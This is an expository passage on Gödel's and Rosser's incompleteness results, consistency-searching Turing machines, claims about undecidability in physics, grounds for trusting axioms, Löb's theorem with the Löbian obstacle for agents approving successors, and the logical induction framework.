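Consistency alone does not prevent T from proving the falsehood that M halts, since no finite number of steps refutes "M will halt eventually". Gödel ruled this out by assuming ω-consistency, a stronger condition under which T never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks that property. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough for incompleteness if we choose a different statement. Let R be a machine that searches T's proofs for one about its own output. R outputs 1 if it first finds a proof that R outputs 0, and outputs 0 if it first finds a proof that R does not output 0. In either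 case R halts after finitely many steps, so T can also prove what R actually outputs, which contradicts the proof R found. A consistent T therefore proves neither statement.

Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel’s theorems* that the second theorem comes from carrying out part of the first theorem's proof inside T. In the version with M, T can prove that if T is consistent, M never halts. If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that M never halts, which T cannot do if it is consistent.

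Even without this theorem, a proof of T's consistency from T's own axioms would be poor evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

### A machine that searches for a contradiction

A machine could work through every proof in ZFC and halt if it found a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine will never halt, but ZFC cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

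Researchers have built machines like this and competed to make them small. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described one with 7,910 states in 2016. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record stood at 432 states from August 2025 until 11 October 2026, and then fell four times in ten days, to 215. The rules of the 215-state machine fit in a table with 430 entries.

A small mistake in such a table could make the machine run forever for an uninteresting reason. Ligocki and House, who study these machines, warned that the designs up to the 432-state record might contain minor bugs. The 7,910-state machine also depends on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. The last three records come with proofs in Rocq, which people wrote with help from AI models.

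Several of the machines look for a contradiction in a theory weaker than ZFC, which lacks the axiom of choice and an axiom that forbids sets from containing themselves. House explains that this makes no difference, because anyone who found a contradiction in ZFC could translate its proof into a proof of a contradiction in the weaker theory. So the two theories are either both consistent or both inconsistent.

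Suppose the computer attached to the tank's pump runs the 215-state machine. The tank will overflow if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, then for any given number of steps the operator can prove that the machine will not halt by then, if only by simulating that many steps. But she cannot prove from ZFC that it will never halt.

The machine also limits what ZFC can prove about S(*n*), the longest run in the busy beaver problem. Suppose ZFC proved that S(215) is some number *b*. We could then run the machine for *b* steps, see that it had not halted, and prove in ZFC that it never will. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(215). It can prove the value of S(5), but nobody knows which *n* from 6 to 215 is the first for which it cannot prove S(*n*). Aaronson has conjectured that this *n* is at most 20.

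### Does incompleteness limit physics?

Some physicists have concluded that there can be no complete theory of physics. Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, called a set of laws complete if it would let us, at least in principle, predict the future as accurately as we liked from the state of the universe at one time. *The Relativity of Existence* (2012) quotes his argument from a 2003 lecture that a physical theory is a mathematical model, so if some mathematical results have no proof, there are physical problems whose outcome nobody can predict.

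The 215-state machine is a counterexample if "complete" has Hawking's meaning. Its table determines everything it will do, and anyone can find its state after a million steps by running it that long. Whether it ever halts, with no limit on the number of steps, cannot be settled in ZFC.

Freeman Dyson also argued from Gödel's theorem that physics is inexhaustible, though he welcomed the idea. *Goedel and Physics* reports that he regarded incompleteness as an insurance policy against science coming to an end. Dyson conceded the point when the logician Solomon Feferman replied that, although the equations of physics cannot settle every statement of arithmetic, the theorem does not show whether they describe the physical world completely.

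Faizal, Krauss and colleagues revived the argument in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025). They expect a theory of quantum gravity to be consistent, to include arithmetic and to have axioms that a computer can list, so some truths in its language would have no proof from its axioms. They claim that these truths include physical facts, such as the microscopic states of particular black holes. They conclude that no algorithm can describe everything in nature, and therefore that the universe cannot be a computer simulation.

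Gödel's theorem does not support the claim about black holes. It guarantees that some statements about numbers or machines have no proof, but not that a given physical fact is among them. Faizal and colleagues also rely on a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints a piece of text. Chaitin proved that a theory cannot prove that any particular text has a complexity above a certain limit. Faizal and colleagues take this to imply that no sentence above a certain complexity has a proof or a disproof. But if *n* is a long number with no pattern, "*n* = *n*" is a very complex sentence with a very short proof.

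In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) uses Conway's Game of Life to answer the claim that no computer could simulate the universe. The game is a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a few fixed rules. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, yet an ordinary computer can run the rules one step at a time. Showing that no computer could simulate the universe would require evidence that nature solves problems no algorithm can solve, and Redden points out that there is none.

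Faizal and colleagues also appeal to an argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human understanding goes beyond any algorithm because people can see that Gödel's unprovable statements are true. But people can see only that such a statement is true if T is consistent, and T can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, they need a reason to believe that T is consistent.

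Other replies to the physicists claim too much. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* (2019) describes the argument that physics escapes Gödel's theorem because it uses geometry, which is complete. This cannot be true of all physics, since Moore's particle can carry out any computation. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) argues that physicists can always choose axioms that imply the theorems they need. They can do this for any particular statement, but no list of axioms that a computer could produce would settle every statement, and physicists would need a reason to believe each axiom they added.

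### Grounds for believing that axioms are consistent

The easiest way to prove that ZFC is consistent is to add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom. The new theory proves in one line that the 215-state machine never halts, but this should not reassure anyone who doubted ZFC. The new theory also cannot prove its own consistency.

In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen found a more informative consistency proof for Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. It uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1 and ω + 2, and later ω², ω³ and ω to the power ω. Someone who counts down from ω has to step to some finite number, say 1,000, and will then reach 0 in at most 1,000 more steps. Counting down from a larger ordinal can take far longer, but it also ends.

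Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in Peano arithmetic and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. A single such proof would therefore produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. If no such sequence exists below ε₀, Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Peano arithmetic cannot prove that all these descents end, because it could then prove its own consistency. The rest of Gentzen's argument uses assumptions much weaker than Peano arithmetic. The argument therefore gives a new reason to trust Peano arithmetic to someone who finds it obvious that the descents end, but not to someone who doubts that they do. Nobody has a comparable proof for ZFC. The known proofs of its consistency assume at least as much as ZFC does, and often also assume that even larger sets exist.

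People also trust the axioms because they seem true. Peano's axioms describe the familiar whole numbers, and a contradiction cannot follow from true statements. Many set theorists similarly picture sets as forming in stages, with each set containing only things from earlier stages. On this picture, no set can contain itself, and there is no set of all sets.

However, false axioms can also seem true. Gottlob Frege's system, which he began to publish in 1893, implied that every condition determines a set of the things that satisfy it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell asked him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, so Frege's axioms were inconsistent. The picture of sets as formed in stages avoids this contradiction, but George Boolos argued that it does not justify every axiom of ZFC.

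The remaining evidence for ZFC's consistency is that mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction. We cannot use the rule of three to turn this record into a probability, because theorems are not independent trials with a fixed chance of failure. Still, the record is much better evidence than watching the 215-state machine, which works through proofs mechanically and would take an immense time to reach any interesting ones. Mathematicians look where a contradiction seems most likely, and they have found some quickly in systems stronger than ZFC. For example, William Reinhardt proposed an extremely strong axiom about infinite sets in the late 1960s, and within a few years Kenneth Kunen proved that it contradicts ZFC. Contradictions that take longer to find may still be undiscovered, so such cases do not show that all contradictions turn up early.

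A contradiction in ZFC would probably have little effect on the operator's trust in her tank, because the two-case proof needs only simple facts about numbers and mathematical induction, which would be among the last things mathematicians gave up. The consistency of the axioms is a far safer assumption than the one she makes about the inflow.

### Judging axioms by their consequences

Gödel thought that mathematicians could also justify new axioms by their consequences. In a 1947 essay on the continuum problem, a question about the sizes of infinite sets, he wrote that an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and help solve so many problems, that people should accept it as they accept a well-established physical theory. By "verifiable" he meant that mathematicians could prove the consequences without the axiom, though perhaps with much more work.

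Penelope Maddy developed this view in *Believing the Axioms* (1988). She distinguished intrinsic reasons for an axiom, which come from the concept of a set, from extrinsic reasons, which come from the axiom's consequences. She showed that set theorists have long used both.

For example, a new axiom led to a conclusion about infinite games that mathematicians later confirmed without it. In these games, two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever, and one of them wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance. In 1970 Donald Martin proved that for a large class of such sets, one of the players has a winning strategy. His proof used the new axiom, which says that there are enormous infinite sets, called measurable cardinals, that ZFC cannot prove to exist. In 1975 he proved the result for most of the same games from ZFC alone.

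One objection is that judging axioms by their consequences makes mathematics partly inductive. A false axiom can have many true consequences, just as false rules about the video game led to a true conclusion. Useful axioms can also contradict each other. The axiom of constructibility, which allows only sets that can be defined in a certain way from earlier ones, answers many questions that ZFC leaves open, including the continuum problem. But Dana Scott proved in 1961 that it rules out measurable cardinals, whose existence is another useful axiom.

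The objection is right about how people come to accept such axioms, but it is no less certain that the theorems follow from them. Even if mathematicians come to reject measurable cardinals, it will still be true that if such cardinals exist, Martin's first result holds. A mathematician who refused all inductive support for axioms would have to rely on the axioms seeming true, as Frege did.

### Löb's theorem

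An agent that reasons from axioms can prove very little about the reliability of its own proofs. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system containing enough arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S" only for statements S that it can already prove.

The formula □X means that T proves X. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if □X, then X", then T proves X. So unless T already proves X, it cannot prove that a proof of X in T would be reliable.

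The derivation uses three facts about theories such as Peano arithmetic and ZFC, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- **(a)** If T proves X, then T proves □X.
- **(b)** T proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y. The arrow means "if … then".
- **(c)** T proves □X → □□X.

Suppose that T proves □X → X. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a statement L that T proves to be equivalent to □L → X. Then T proves each of the following:

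1. L → (□L → X), from the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → X)), from line 1 by (a).
3. □L → □(□L → X), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □X), from line 3 by (b).
5. □L → □□L, by (c).
6. □L → □X, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → X, from line 6 and the supposition that □X → X.
8. L, since line 7 is equivalent to L.
9. □L, from line 8 by (a).
10. X, from lines 7 and 9.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from applying Löb's theorem to the sentence "0 = 1". A theory that proves its own consistency proves that 0 = 1 has no proof. It therefore proves that if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1, because a conditional with a false first part is true. By Löb's theorem, it then proves that 0 = 1.

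The theorem also creates a problem for formal theories of knowledge. Many logics that philosophers and economists use include the rule that whatever an agent knows is true, written □X → X. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-reference.

### Agents that act only on proofs

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that build their own successors. Suppose an agent controls the tank and sets a drain rate only after proving from T that the rate is safe. It considers handing control to a faster program that uses the same axioms and follows the same policy. The agent cannot predict which rates the successor will choose, since it would gain little from the handover if it could.

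To approve the successor, the agent has to prove, for every rate *d*, that if T proves that *d* is safe, then *d* is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every rate is safe, including any that would make the tank overflow. If T is consistent and some rate has no proof of safety, the agent cannot justify the handover this way, even if the successor would be perfectly reliable. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is harder than approving a single action because the first agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement the second might make.

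Löb's theorem can lead an agent to a bad choice even without a successor. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Let X be "if I take the $5 note, I get $5, and if I take the $10 note, I get nothing". The agent's program searches for a proof of X and takes the $5 note if it finds one. The agent can prove that if X has a proof, X is true, because it would find the proof, take the $5 note and get $5, and the claim about the $10 note would be true because it didn't take that note. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof, so an agent with enough time finds it and takes the $5 note. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses such "spurious proofs" as a possible weakness of highly intelligent systems.

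The simplest way around the obstacle to delegation is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves about the safety of drain rates is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, but after 100 handovers the last agent has only T and cannot approve another.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. In one, roughly, agent number *n* trusts the next agent's proofs provided that *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each agent can check its own number by calculation, but none can prove that all the numbers will pass, since that would amount to proving set theory consistent. An endless sequence can also run into the procrastination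 paradox. If each agent has to make sure that some agent eventually presses a button, each may prove that a later agent will press it, and none ever does.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead changes the logic, proposing two systems of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Another option is to restrict what a successor may change. For example, the agent can hand over control to any program whose drain rates must pass the tank's gatekeeper, without trusting that program's proofs. This works when the agent can write down a simple test for safety, but the test may also reject some safe plans.

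*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether agents should rely on proof. It argues that an agent must assume prior probabilities to prove anything about its environment, and that because these are arbitrary, its proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The argument is right about these assumptions, but the agent may also make errors in reasoning from them. Checking a proof can reduce those errors, so the two methods are not always equally reliable.

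### Probabilities for unproved statements

Instead of requiring proof, an agent could give each unproved statement a probability. Ordinary probability theory treats every logical truth as certain, so Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a replacement in *Logical Induction* (2016).

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Each day, a theorem prover proves more statements and the market sets new prices. A trader is a program that chooses which shares to buy and sell. Its possible profits and losses are those it would have under any assignment of truth values that fits what the theorem prover has proved so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible profits grow without limit.

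A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states as its main theorem that, for any program that lists proven sentences over time, some computable market satisfies the criterion.

For example, take a series of statements that certain very distant digits of π are 7. Suppose a tenth of these digits are 7, with no pattern an efficient program could detect. If the market kept pricing the statements at 30 cents, a trader could sell one share in each and pay out $1 a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 20 cents per share. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so the price has to approach 10 cents. The market reaches this probability long before anyone calculates the digits.

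The algorithm sets prices for a market called a logical inductor. It combines more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and looks for prices at which the combination can make almost no profit. Schurz's meta-induction also learns from competing methods and has a guarantee relative to them, but a logical inductor has the advantage that its rivals eventually include every efficient trader.

The market prices claims about the 215-state machine much as a careful observer would. If ZFC is consistent, then for any computable function *f*, the price on day *n* of "the machine will not halt within *f*(*n*) steps" approaches $1. But if the market is given only what ZFC proves, the price of "the machine will never halt" never approaches $1, because ZFC does not prove it.

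A logical inductor can also trust its later judgements. It learns to estimate its own current prices accurately. Supposing that its price for a statement will be above 90 cents at some later date, it gives the statement a probability of about 90% or more today. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the trust is approximate and concerns probabilities rather than proofs. Self-reference does limit how precisely the market can estimate its own prices. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the statement would be true and traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above 50 cents, the statement would be false and they would sell. The price therefore approaches 50 cents as the market learns from each day's version of the statement.

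An agent needs more than this self-trust to approve a successor. It would also have to show that the successor's actions are good when its beliefs are good, and small doubts about many separate actions can add up.

The algorithm is impractical because it finds prices by brute-force search. With only ten statements and prices in whole cents, there are 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, combinations, and the number of statements grows every day. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. A logical inductor could have given Pólya's conjecture a high probability through hundreds of millions of successful cases and still satisfied the criterion.
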